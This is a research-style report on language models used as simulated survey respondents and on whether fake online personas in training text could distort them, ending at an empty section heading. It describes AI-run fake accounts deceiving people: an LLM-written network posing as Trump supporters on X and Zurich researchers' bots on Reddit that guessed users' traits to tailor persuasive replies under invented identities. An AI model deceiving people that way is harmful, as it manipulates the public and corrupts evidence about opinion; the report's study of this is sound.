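# Fake online personas and the validity of language models as simulated survey respondents

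## Simulated respondents, fake accounts and training data

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a language model produces when told to answer as people with given characteristics, such as age, race, state and party. Each invented survey-taker is a simulated respondent. Companies, researchers and some pollsters use silicon samples to estimate what a survey of humans would find, mainly because simulation is much faster and cheaper. The practice goes back to a 2023 study in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the backgrounds of American voters.

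A model can imitate a group only because its training text included writing by and about that group, and impostors wrote some of it. For years, governments, political operatives and hired firms have run social media accounts under the names of invented people, often posing as members of the groups that pollsters study. If a model learned from these accounts' posts, a simulated survey of the group might repeat opinions that an influence operation made up. It is an open question whether this happens and whether the effect would be large enough to matter.

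### How a silicon sample is made

The simplest way to simulate a survey respondent is to give a language model a survey question and a persona prompt, which describes the person it should answer as. The prompt might be "Answer as a 34-year-old woman who lives in Ohio, did not finish college and usually votes Republican", and the question might be whether her state should spend more on public transport, less, or about the same. The model computes a probability for each possible next word and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce "less" on one run and "about the same" on the next. Suppose a researcher runs the prompt and question 100 times and gets 22 answers of "more", 41 of "less" and 37 of "about the same".

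The researcher does the same for other profiles and weights each by its share of the population. If people who fit the Ohio profile made up 2% of the adults under study, they would add 0.02 × 22, or 0.44 percentage points, to the overall figure for "more". The sum over all profiles is the topline, the result for the whole population. To get an estimate for Republicans, the researcher takes the same sum over the Republican profiles alone and divides it by their combined weight. The subgroup error is the gap between that estimate and the answers of real Republicans.

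In practice, most people spread the runs over many profiles. Silver Bulletin's *ai polls are fake polls*, a newsletter article from April 2026, describes the basic method as giving a model one profile and one question, then repeating this a few thousand times with different profiles. The survey firm Verasight, which sells access to human respondents and so has a stake in the comparison, built a more careful version for the 2026 midterms. According to its *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the firm started from a table that divides the population into 21 million cells, each a combination of traits. It adjusted the table to match the 2024 election result and current figures for party identification, then drew 1,000 personas for each state. An OpenAI model, GPT-6-sol, gave each persona's probability of voting for each candidate.

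Nicole Meister, a graduate student at Stanford, and her team tested ways to get a realistic spread of answers from a model, according to Stanford University (2025). The probabilities that the model assigned internally to the answer options did not look much like human distributions. Asking the model to simulate 30 people's answers at once, or to state the likely distribution in words, came closer. The results improved further when the prompt included real figures on how the group being simulated had answered a related question.

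Commercial systems add more information about each simulated person. The start-up Aaru feeds its simulated respondents the news that such people would be likely to read. Electric Twin, also a start-up, uses its customers' own data about the target audience and averages predictions from several models and prompts. The most individualized kind of simulation is the digital twin, which simulates one real person using that person's records or interviews, though companies also use the term more loosely.

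None of these methods collects new observations of the public. Silver Bulletin and Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, both stress that a silicon sample uses existing text and data to predict what a survey would find. Recht sees nothing wrong with using a model to predict an election, but he is much more doubtful that simulated answers can measure what people think. The quality of the text behind a silicon sample matters a good deal.

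### Who uses simulated respondents in 2026

Most of the visible money is in market research. Dina (2026) reported in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* that Simile, a year-old company in Palo Alto, had reached a valuation of $2 billion. In autumn 2025 the pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's simulated people to look for ways to make patients more likely to follow their prescriptions. Simile's other clients include Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront, and Aaru's clients include EY and McDonald's. Among established survey companies, Qualtrics and Ipsos are developing synthetic panels, and YouGov (2026) promotes its own digital twins.

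It is harder to see how much political campaigns use simulated respondents. One Democratic pollster told Silver Bulletin that any campaign using the method was keeping very quiet about it. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale, whose team has written rules for parties that want to try simulated focus groups. Under those rules, parties may use them for internal brainstorming, but not to decide whether to enter an alliance or to find out how voters make sense of politics.

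Survey researchers also use simulated respondents to prepare surveys of humans. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, gives the example of testing three wordings of a question about eating fruit on simulated respondents, to catch ambiguity before any human sees them. Simulations can also help forecast who will not reply, or direct interviews towards people whose answers the model predicts with least confidence. In an article, researchers at QUT, an Australian university, suggest a similar use in experiments, where simulated reactions to several versions of a vaccination message could supplement a pilot study. In all these cases the findings still come from human answers, so a distorted simulation wastes effort but does not by itself produce a false finding about the public.

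A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the profession's main body in the United States, covered the subject in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). According to Ricottone's notes on the document, its list of uses includes pretesting, filling in missing answers after a survey, and generating synthetic data outright.

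Simulated answers become a problem when they are published as if people had given them. In March 2026 Axios reported that 88% of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem. The figure came from respondents that Aaru had simulated for Heartland Forward. 50+1, a site that collects polls, used the case to explain why it excludes such results. Weatherby and Recht recount in *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* that Axios later added a clarification. Around the same time, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 simulated respondents to a sample of 373 people.

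AAPOR members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June. It now requires researchers to identify simulated respondents as AI-generated and to describe how they generated them. It also reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come primarily from humans. Pew Research Center interviews only real people for its published findings, though it has tested simulating respondents, most recently in Smith (2026), *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys*.

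### How a model learns from text

A model's training corpus is the text it learns from, and much of it usually comes from the web. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of pages saved by crawlers, which are programs that follow links from page to page. They add books, computer code, licensed material and sometimes posts from platforms they own or pay for. Public crawls leave out most pages behind a login.

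The next step is text extraction, in which software tries to separate a saved page's main text from its menus, advertisements and formatting code. Filters then remove a large share of what remains. Typical filters remove duplicates, pages in unwanted languages, and sites on blocklists. Others score each page for quality, often by how closely it resembles text the developer chose as a good example. These quality filters can remove gibberish, but they cannot directly check whether the author of a fluent comment exists.

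In pretraining, the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a passage from the corpus. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 10% and about 0.7 for 50%. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty. If comments that begin "As a nurse in Ohio" tend to continue in a certain way, the model predicts better when it learns that pattern. Persona prompts work because of such patterns, and a comment by someone pretending to be a nurse counts in the calculation exactly as a real nurse's comment does.

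The result is a base model, which can only continue text. Instruction tuning turns it into an assistant by training it further on examples of requests with good replies, and usually on ratings of its own replies. This training uses far less text than pretraining but changes the model's behaviour a great deal. It can make some learned patterns very unlikely to appear in an answer without necessarily erasing them.

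### Fake personas and what to keep apart from them

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. The definition covers true messages as well as false ones. Many operations rely on fake personas, which are online accounts whose owners pose as people who do not exist or otherwise misrepresent who they are. In the best-known case, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran accounts that posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists.

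Platforms call the organised use of fake personas coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) described it as networks of accounts and pages that coordinate to deceive others about their identity and their activities. *Inauthentic Behavior*, the current policy of Facebook's owner, Meta, limits the term to operations in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic.

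Unlike fake accounts, propaganda under its publisher's own name does not attribute opinions to invented members of the public. An article on a state broadcaster's website may well change what a model writes about a war, but it is not presented as the view of a retired teacher in Georgia, so it gives the model no false evidence about what retired teachers think. Ordinary spam, such as links to an online pharmacy, often hides its owner but contains few opinions that a survey would ask about.

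Real people with extreme views need the most care, because their posts can look just like those of a fake persona. Their posts are still evidence about at least one real member of the group. If they post more than others in the group, a model may overestimate how common their views are, and removing fake accounts would not correct this. Meta says that it enforces its policy regardless of content or ideology, which in principle separates real people with extreme views from fake personas. However, some accounts in a removed network may belong to real people. Facebook's 2019 rule for domestic campaigns covered authentic accounts that were directly involved, so a count of removed accounts can overstate the number of invented people.

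### From a fake account to an error in a survey

For fake personas to distort a silicon sample by way of training, all of the following would have to hold:

1. The operators publish the text where a crawler or a data collector can reach it. Goldstein and colleagues note that operations have spread into small WhatsApp groups and Telegram channels, and a public crawl would miss much of that.
2. Someone archives the text before the platform deletes it, or a copy survives elsewhere.
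3. Extraction and filtering keep it, together with some sign of who the author claimed to be. A profile picture and a biography often sit apart from the post, so a comment that never mentions its supposed author's race or home state may reach the corpus with no group attached.
4. The model learns a connection between the group and the opinion. Genuine posts, news coverage and published polls about the same group all compete with the fake text. On approval of Donald Trump, for instance, pollsters have published thousands of results, as Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* points out.
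5. The connection survives instruction tuning.
6. The persona prompt and the survey question together call it up. Fake posts about police shootings may have no bearing on a question about public transport.

Most of these conditions are matters of degree, but if any one of them failed completely, the survey would avoid this distortion. Some may be getting easier to satisfy. Investigators have often caught operations because many accounts pasted the same text, and a filter for duplicates would also remove much of that text from a corpus. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to let propagandists word every message differently, which would make the accounts harder to catch and their text harder to filter out. Instruction tuning may work in the other direction. The Democratic pollster John Hagner told Silver Bulletin he had heard at meetings that early experiments failed to make simulated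 respondents as racist, sexist or negative as human ones. If instruction tuning is the reason, it might also suppress the angrier output of fake personas.

As of December 2026, no known study has tested the whole chain from a fake persona's post to an error in a simulated survey. Researchers have studied some steps separately by searching web archives for known propaganda, training models on planted text, and comparing simulated answers with human ones. The full chain is therefore an inference, even where the evidence for a single step is good. Recht describes the academic dispute over silicon samples as one about measurement, interpretation and whether the surveys capture anything real.

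### Two side routes

Fake text can also reach a simulated respondent without any training. Many systems now search the web while they compose an answer, and Aaru deliberately supplies its simulated respondents with news. A page published yesterday can therefore affect today's result without passing through the archive, the training filters or the instruction tuning. Companies already try to exploit this kind of exposure. In *Synthetic everything is warping America*, the Axios reporter Rothschild (2026) describes firms that post product rankings in their own favour across the web, hoping that chatbots will absorb and repeat them to consumers. A network of fake personas could do the same with political opinions, and the remedy would be to control what the model reads during the survey.

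The other route is through the benchmark survey, the human survey against which researchers judge the simulated answers. Many online surveys use opt-in panels, which people sign up for themselves, often for a reward. These panels attract bogus respondents, who click through without answering truthfully, and fraudsters who use AI to complete surveys in bulk. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026 notes that bogus respondents lean towards positive answers such as "yes" or "approve", and *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Atske, 2026) reports that no single method reliably solves the problem. A gap between simulated and human answers may therefore come from errors in the human data. If a company builds its simulated respondents from one opt-in survey and checks them against another, both surveys may contain the same false answers, and the resulting agreement will look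 like accuracy.

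## The first silicon sample: GPT-3 and American voters

Argyle and colleagues coined the term "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many* (2022), which *Political Analysis* published the following year. They used the largest version of GPT-3, a base model from 2020. Their scores are now only of historical interest, but researchers still use their concepts. For instance, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) applies their standard to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and reports meaningful gaps between simulated and human answers.

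The standard is algorithmic fidelity, which means how closely a model's associations between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds match those in real human groups. People usually spoke of a language model's bias as a single lean. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had many biases, for and against many groups, and that a description of the speaker could bring out the one that fitted. They proposed four criteria:

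- Social science Turing test: people cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Backward continuity: a reader of the answer can infer the background that the model was given.
- Forward continuity: the answer follows naturally from the background and the question in form, tone and content.
- Pattern correspondence: answers and backgrounds are related to each other in the same ways as in human data.

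They asked for repeated support across groups, measures and data sources rather than setting a pass mark. The fourth criterion matters most for the problem of fake personas. A competent troll also tries to pass as human, sound like a member of the group and stay in character, so a model that had learned a group's voice entirely from trolls might still meet the first three criteria.

### Four words, a vote and an interview

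The first test started from a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. For each of 2,107 respondents, the researchers wrote a short first-person backstory giving the person's ideology, party, race, gender, income and age. One included the lines "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white. I am male." It ended with a lead-in to four words describing Democrats, and GPT-3 supplied "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". The backstories were coarse, and described everyone aged 40 to 60 as "old", for example.

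The researchers then hired 2,873 people to judge the human and simulated lists without telling them which was which. The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance. GPT-3's lists therefore contained recognisable signs of party, though weaker ones than the human lists.

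The second test simulated votes using the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. The researchers built each backstory from up to ten of a respondent's answers, covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing, political discussion, feelings about the flag, and home state. The backstory ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers then added up the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to next words that indicated each candidate, such as "Trump", "Donald" and "republican" for Trump. They ignored all other words and rescaled the two totals to sum to 1. If the Trump words had a total probability of 12% and the Clinton words 8%, the respondent's simulated probability of voting for Trump would be 12/20, or 60%.

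| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Individual agreement, everyone | Individual agreement, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

To calculate individual agreement, the researchers counted any probability above 50% as a Republican vote and compared it with the respondent's reported vote. They also calculated tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how closely two yes-or-no answers would be related if each reflected an underlying continuous scale. These were 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three years. The 2020 result was impressive in one respect, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, before the election.

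But 2020 had the worst topline error, six percentage points, as well as the best individual agreement. This is possible because agreement depends only on which side of 50% each prediction falls. Suppose fake posts had raised the simulated probability of a Republican vote from 10% to 35% throughout some group. Every member would still count as a Democratic voter, so the agreement score would not change. The average probability would rise, but a large error in a small group can have little effect on the average for the whole sample.

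Agreement is also easy to achieve in groups that vote almost unanimously. GPT-3 matched 97% of Black respondents' votes in 2012, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement. Argyle and colleagues warn that kappa becomes unreliable when nearly everyone gives the same answer. That is a fair defence of the low kappa, but the same near-unanimity makes the 97% weak evidence that GPT-3 could tell one Black voter from another.

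Much of the accuracy came from political labels in the backstory. When the researchers removed elements one or two at a time, party predicted the vote better than ideology, and no single element did as well as the full backstory. For strong partisans, agreement was 97% in every year. The vote test is therefore rather insensitive to fake personas, because GPT-3 would have learned the same connection between party and vote from an impostor posing as a conservative Trump supporter as from a real one.

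In the third test, GPT-3 read a mock interview containing a real person's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 ANES and then answered a twelfth. The researchers used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, to compare how strongly each pair of items was associated in the human and simulated data. The mean difference was only 0.026, although overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in a mean difference. This is the study's broadest evidence of pattern correspondence, but all twelve questions were about demographics, religious attendance, patriotism, political engagement, ideology, party or voting. None was about a policy, so the test could not detect an invented opinion on, say, policing or immigration.

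### What reweighting can and cannot repair

The writers of web text are not a cross-section of the public, and this looks like a fatal objection to polling a language model. The reply to it is the main theoretical contribution of *Out of One, Many*. Let V be an answer and B a background. The topline is then the weighted sum

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. P(V | B) is the probability that someone with background B gives answer V, and P(B) is the share of people who have that background. If a researcher asks the model a question without specifying a speaker, the answer reflects something like the mix of backgrounds in the training corpus. In a silicon sample, the researcher takes P(B) from a representative survey or a census and uses the model only for P(V | B). It then doesn't matter that some groups write far more than others.

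The argument works if the model's P(V | B) is right, a condition that Argyle and colleagues state. Fake personas can distort this term. To see how, suppose that 40% of a country's adults are retirees and 60% are younger people. A pollster asks about a proposed tax, which 30% of retirees and 60% of younger people support. True support is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 60% = 48%.

Now suppose that retirees wrote only 10% of the relevant text. An unweighted reading of the corpus gives 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 60 = 57%. Reweighting brings the figure back to 48%, as intended. Next, suppose that fake personas wrote a fifth of the text that appears to come from retirees, and that all of them supported the tax. Apparent support among retirees rises to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44%. A model that copied these frequencies would produce the results in the last two rows:

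| Estimate | Retirees | Younger people | Topline |
|---|---|---|---|
| True opinion | 30% | 60% | 48% |
| Corpus mix, no fake text | 30% | 60% | 57% |
| Reweighted, no fake text | 30% | 60% | 48% |
| Corpus mix, with fake text | 44% | 60% | 58.4% |
| Reweighted, with fake text | 44% | 60% | 53.6% |

Reweighting still helps overall, cutting the topline error from 10.4 points to 5.6. But it doesn't reduce the 14-point error among retirees, and it raises the fake posts' contribution to the topline from 1.4 points in the corpus mix to 5.6, because it quadruples the weight on retirees. Reweighting scales up groups that write little online, and it takes fewer fake posts to change those groups' apparent opinions.

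If a fraction f of a group's apparent text is fake, real support is p and support in the fake text is q, the subgroup error is f × (q − p). The topline error is that figure multiplied by the group's share of the population. Impostors who reproduce the group's real spread of opinion therefore add no error to the estimate, however many there are. They only make the group look bigger, which reweighting corrects.

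The one-fifth figure in this example is illustrative, and a later section estimates how large the shift could realistically be. The example also leaves out the published polls and news reports that compete with fake text.

Real but atypical posters also distort P(V | B), but a researcher can partly correct for them by adding details such as interest in politics to the persona prompt. Adding details helps less against fake personas, because their operators can claim any of those characteristics.

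### A harder test with ChatGPT

Researchers can check, at least in part, whether a model's P(V | B) is right for real groups by comparing it with a human survey. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) did this for attitudes instead of votes in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, using OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, an instruction-tuned model. Each persona prompt gave the demographic and political characteristics of a real respondent to the 2016 or 2020 ANES. The model then rated 16 groups, including the parties, racial and religious groups, liberals and conservatives, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Simulating each of the 7,530 human respondents 30 times produced 3,614,400 ratings.

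Overall, the simulated ratings put the groups in roughly the right order, and every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a loose standard because human ratings vary widely. The gaps were easier to see within each party. Simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. The differences reached 10 to 20 points on the thermometer, enough to make American society look more hostile than it was.

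Simulated respondents also resembled one another too much. Bisbee and colleagues showed the consequences with a common planning exercise, calculating how many people to interview to detect a change. They used the gap between partisans' ratings of their own side and the other side, which averaged 47.4 points in 2012. In the later human data, the gap had grown by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. In ChatGPT's data, it had grown by 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1. The required sample is proportional to the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the change, so the human figures call for nearly ten times as many interviews. A researcher who relied on ChatGPT would plan to interview 33 partisans when aiming for a 99% chance of detecting the change.

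The most damaging result for social scientists is that regressions on simulated answers often produced different coefficients from the same regressions on human answers. In this study, a coefficient estimates how much a thermometer rating changes with one characteristic, such as education, when the others stay the same. The team ran 22 regressions on each set of answers. Of the coefficients from ChatGPT, 48% differed significantly from their human counterparts, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. Summaries of the paper sometimes omit that the 32% applies only to coefficients that differed significantly. These reversed coefficients were about 15% of the total (0.48 × 0.32), which would still lead to many wrong conclusions. Coefficients for ideology matched the human results best, while the simulated data exaggerated the effect of party.

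Removing the political details from the persona prompt made the errors much larger for politically charged groups, but removing only the demographic details barely changed the average error. This hints that a persona's race or age had little influence once the prompt included the person's politics. If so, fake text tied to a racial group would have less opportunity to affect the answers. The evidence is weak, though, because answers can change while the average error stays the same.

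The researchers also ran one prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings were close to April's, but in July the coldest ratings were noticeably warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler. OpenAI had updated the model on June 25. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that further training on human feedback or new training text could explain the change, but outsiders can't tell which.

The study gives no real support for linking the exaggerated hostility to influence operations that tried to inflame American politics. Genuine partisans who post a lot could have produced the same pattern, and so could a model that exaggerates the views associated with a party label. The July rerun also calls for caution, because an update by the developer changed how extreme the answers to questions about 2016 and 2020 were. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to vary or at least inspect ChatGPT's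 training text, which OpenAI had not released.

### Reddit links in GPT-3's corpus

More is public about GPT-3's training text, part of which was selected using votes that fake accounts could cast. This method came from its predecessor, GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted web pages that humans had already sorted for quality. They collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, if the link had earned at least 3 karma, Reddit's score based on upvotes and downvotes. The resulting corpus, WebText, drew on 45 million links and contained about 8 million documents after cleaning.

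OpenAI used an expanded version of WebText for GPT-3, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It made up 22% of the training mix, and training passed through it about 2.9 times. Another 60% came from filtered Common Crawl pages. To select them, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish the original WebText, Wikipedia and books from raw Common Crawl pages, then gave each page a score s between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to the first group. The published sampling rule implies that a page was kept with probability (2 − s)⁻⁹, which is about 42% for a score of 0.9, under 3% for 0.5, and 0.2% for 0. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

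Reddit users therefore had some influence over most of GPT-3's training text. But WebText contains the pages they linked to, not their comments. A troll who posed as a Black activist on Reddit could get an article into WebText by linking to it and winning a few votes, but the troll's own comments could enter the training text only through Common Crawl. The article would usually show no sign of the invented activist, so GPT-3 could not learn much from it about what Black activists think, unless its author was also using a false identity.

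OpenAI's software removed duplicates by comparing whole documents, so it may have missed repeated comments. If an operator pasted one comment under fifty different news articles, the fifty pages might have differed enough for the software to keep them all.

There is direct evidence that impostors were on Reddit in those years. In April 2018 Reddit named 944 accounts that it suspected the Internet Research Agency of running. They posed as supporters of American communities, especially the far right and Black Lives Matter, according to DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018). Gizmodo reported that 662 of the accounts had zero karma and 8 had a negative score, so at most 274 had won more votes than they lost. But 13 had more than 10,000 karma, according to Engadget's *Reddit names 944 banned Russian propaganda-linked accounts* (2018), and the most successful had almost 100,000. It often posted in The_Donald,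 a large pro-Trump community. An account like that could easily have gotten links past a threshold of 3 karma.

No known study has measured whether it did. The closest audit is *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which compared GPT-2's corpus with an open replica that kept each page's web address. It found that at least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents were pages shared on The_Donald, and at least 63,000 were pages linked from communities that Reddit had banned or restricted. Among the documents in both corpora that had a reliability rating, 12% came from news sites of low or mixed reliability. The two counts are minimums because the corpora overlapped by only about 29%. They also show where people shared the pages, not whether those people were genuine, and many users of The_Donald were real Trump supporters. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality* (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and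 ran it on American school newspapers, which tested how the filter rated the work of real writers.

Part of the missing study looks feasible. Reddit left the 944 accounts visible, and *Towards Ethical Content-Based Detection of Online Influence Campaigns* (2019) used a full export of their comments to study how such accounts write. A researcher could collect the links the accounts posted and look for them in the replica of WebText. Votes would be much harder to trace because outsiders cannot see Reddit's records of who voted for what. Without those records, a researcher could not tell whether fake accounts had pushed other people's links over the threshold.

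## What takedown reports reveal about fake personas

Estimating the subgroup error from fake personas requires knowing what share of the text that appears to come from a group is theirs, and what opinions they expressed. Platforms and AI companies publish takedown reports describing the networks they have removed. These reports, and the studies built on them, contain a fair amount of information about the opinions but almost none about the share.

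### The Internet Research Agency's invented Americans

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg with Russian government funding, is still the best-documented operator of fake personas, mainly because Twitter (now X) published the IRA accounts' tweets. The October 2018 release contained 10 million tweets from 3,841 IRA accounts and 770 possibly Iranian ones, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018).

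Two researchers at Clemson University, Linvill and Warren (2018), in *Troll Factories*, had already sorted the English-language accounts by reading their posts. They started from 3,841 names on a list from the US House Intelligence Committee. Of these, 1,034 posted nothing between June 2015 and December 2017, and 1,472 wrote mainly in other languages, mostly Russian. The researchers set aside 24 more that had no visible part in the operation, including 18 that behaved like ordinary people, and 178 had posted too little to classify. That left 1,133 accounts of five types:

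| Type | Accounts | Tweets | What the accounts posed as or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right troll | 617 | 663,740 | Populist conservatives and Trump supporters |
| Left troll | 230 | 405,549 | Liberal activists, many of them Black |
| News feed | 54 | 567,846 | Local American news services |
| Hashtag gamer | 110 | 216,895 | Players of a Twitter word game |
| Fearmonger | 122 | 10,161 | Spread an invented story about contaminated turkeys |

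The right and left trolls matter most for silicon samples because they posed as members of groups that pollsters study. They wrote 57% of the tweets in the table.

Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues (2022), in *Black trolls matter*, later obtained Twitter's full file and separated the supposed Black activists from the other left trolls. Three coders judged each account by its name, profile and five random tweets, and at least two had to agree. They found that 107 of the 218 left trolls presented themselves as Black. Not counting retweets, those 107 wrote nearly three times as many tweets as the other 111. The right trolls wrote about twice as many as all the left trolls. The team did not look for fake Black conservatives because it considered real ones extremely rare in American politics, so the study may have missed some.

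The right trolls posted nativist messages and uniformly supported Donald Trump after he won the Republican nomination. They attacked moderate Republicans and the party's Senate leader, Mitch McConnell, but rarely mentioned taxes, abortion or regulation. The left trolls wrote mostly about race. A typical post from @Blacktivists described being handcuffed for no good reason and ended "Never trust a cop". The left trolls also attacked Hillary Clinton and praised her rival Bernie Sanders. IRA accounts that posed as Black activists on the blogging site Tumblr expressed much the same views, according to BuzzFeed News' *Russian Trolls Ran Wild On Tumblr*.

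These choices affect which survey questions could go wrong. Because most real Republicans also supported Trump, the right trolls could distort a simulated Republican's opinion of McConnell more than its opinion of Trump. Black voters backed Clinton by a huge margin in 2016, so hostile posts about her from trolls posing as Black activists differed sharply from the group's real opinion. A researcher looking for the trolls' influence would do better to ask about Clinton than about taxes. Distrust of the police would be a poor test, because many real Black Americans share it and the trolls were copying a real movement.

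The trolls also differed in how clearly their text identified them. Linvill and Warren found that most right trolls had little identifying information beyond a profile picture, typically of an attractive young woman. Several of the supposed Black activists had names such as @Blacktivists and @BlackToLive, which appeared beside every post, and some added hashtags such as #BlackTwitter. Their opinions would be easier for a model to connect with a group, provided that text extraction kept the names.

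### Where the IRA's posts went

Twitter removed the tweets when it suspended the accounts, but copies survive in several places. In its public file, Twitter hid the names and user IDs of all accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers. Freelon and colleagues found only 167 of 3,667 account names visible and had to apply for the complete version. A model trained on the public file would therefore get most posts without the names that had marked the writers as Black activists or Texans. NBC News had published a smaller set of about 200,000 tweets, and Linvill and Warren released one of more than three million. Many replies from other users also stayed on Twitter after the tweets they answered were removed.

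Press coverage may be the most troublesome kind of copy. *Race, Lies and Social Media* reports that "Luisa Haynes", an invented Black activist, gained more than 50,000 followers in just over a year, and that more than two dozen prominent news outlets covered her posts. An article that quoted her before her exposure presents the opinion as that of a young Black woman, whereas Twitter's own release identifies the IRA as the source. The article is also on a professional news site, so a crawler could probably reach it and a quality filter would probably keep it.

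None of these counts shows what share of the posts from accounts presenting themselves as Black activists or conservatives came from the IRA. In one small check, the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute at George Washington University, matched the user IDs that Twitter had made public against a separate collection of about 7.6 million tweets on the events in Charlottesville in August 2017. It found 47 IRA tweets, or about six per million.

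The true number is probably higher because Twitter had hidden most of the IDs, although the visible ones belonged to the accounts with the most followers. Even a hundred times the number found would be only 0.06% of the collection. The share could be far larger in a narrower body of text, such as posts by self-described Black activists, but no known study has measured it.

### Personas written by language models

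The IRA employed people to write many of its posts. In two more recent cases, language models wrote the posts, many of which name the group the writer claims to belong to. These cases are more relevant to silicon samples because the group label does not depend on the profile.

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a network of at least 400 accounts on X. Alethea sells software for detecting such networks. Many of the accounts posed as Trump supporters, and their posts opened with phrases such as "As a conservative" or "I'm a proud Arizona Republican". Over 90 days the network averaged 390 posts a day, or roughly one per account. The accounts only replied to other people's posts, often within 15 minutes. They rarely repeated themselves word for word, which made the network harder to detect, as Goldstein and colleagues had expected of operations that use language models.

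The accounts' opinions were unstable. Most posts praised members of the Trump administration, especially the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. But after the Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it would not release a client list of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, some accounts defended the decision and others attacked Trump over it. A few accounts contradicted themselves about the television presenter Rachel Maddow.

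Alethea attributes this to the models following the mood of news and social media instead of a fixed script. If so, the fake conservatives were partly repeating what real conservatives were saying, and would add less error than expected from their number.

Alethea could not identify the operator, but its evidence that the accounts were fake is fairly strong when taken together: shared creation dates, stolen profile pictures, activity during American office hours, and what looks like an error message from Google's Gemini, posted by mistake. X suspended at least 70 of the accounts during the investigation, so most of the text may still have been online when the report came out.

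Researchers at the University of Zurich left a more complete record. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly ran 34 AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For each post, their system generated sixteen possible replies, used a language model to choose the best and published it after a random delay. In some cases it first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, and tailored the reply to those guesses. The accounts fit the definition of fake personas, although they were part of a study of persuasion rather than a political campaign.

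In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts. In 657 (42.9%), the supposed writer claimed a personal identity, such as a race, a profession or an experience like surviving trauma. A language model labelled the comments, and the researchers checked 100 of its identity labels and found no systematic errors. One of the invented people was a male rape victim who played down the trauma of his assault, according to Live Science.

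In an ordinary influence operation, the sponsor chooses the personas' opinions. On r/ChangeMyView, the accounts had to argue against whatever somebody had just posted, and 93.3% of the comments contained some disagreement or correction. Personas with the same group identity could therefore argue for opposite opinions in different threads. The risk to a simulation is greatest where the most persuasive speaker is an unusual member of the group, such as, perhaps, an assault survivor who minimises the harm of the assault.

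Reddit banned the accounts but allowed the moderators to publish an archive of the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed released their own dataset on GitHub. The text therefore stayed online, and the ban led to a tidier collection than the original threads. The archive is not quite complete, since The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments.

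The archived comments have a median length of 226 words and total roughly 350,000 words. If posts in the X network averaged 40 words, its 400 accounts would need about three weeks to write as much. Zurich's 33 accounts took four months, but they wrote much longer comments and claimed their identities within those longer arguments.

### OpenAI's reports on state-linked operations

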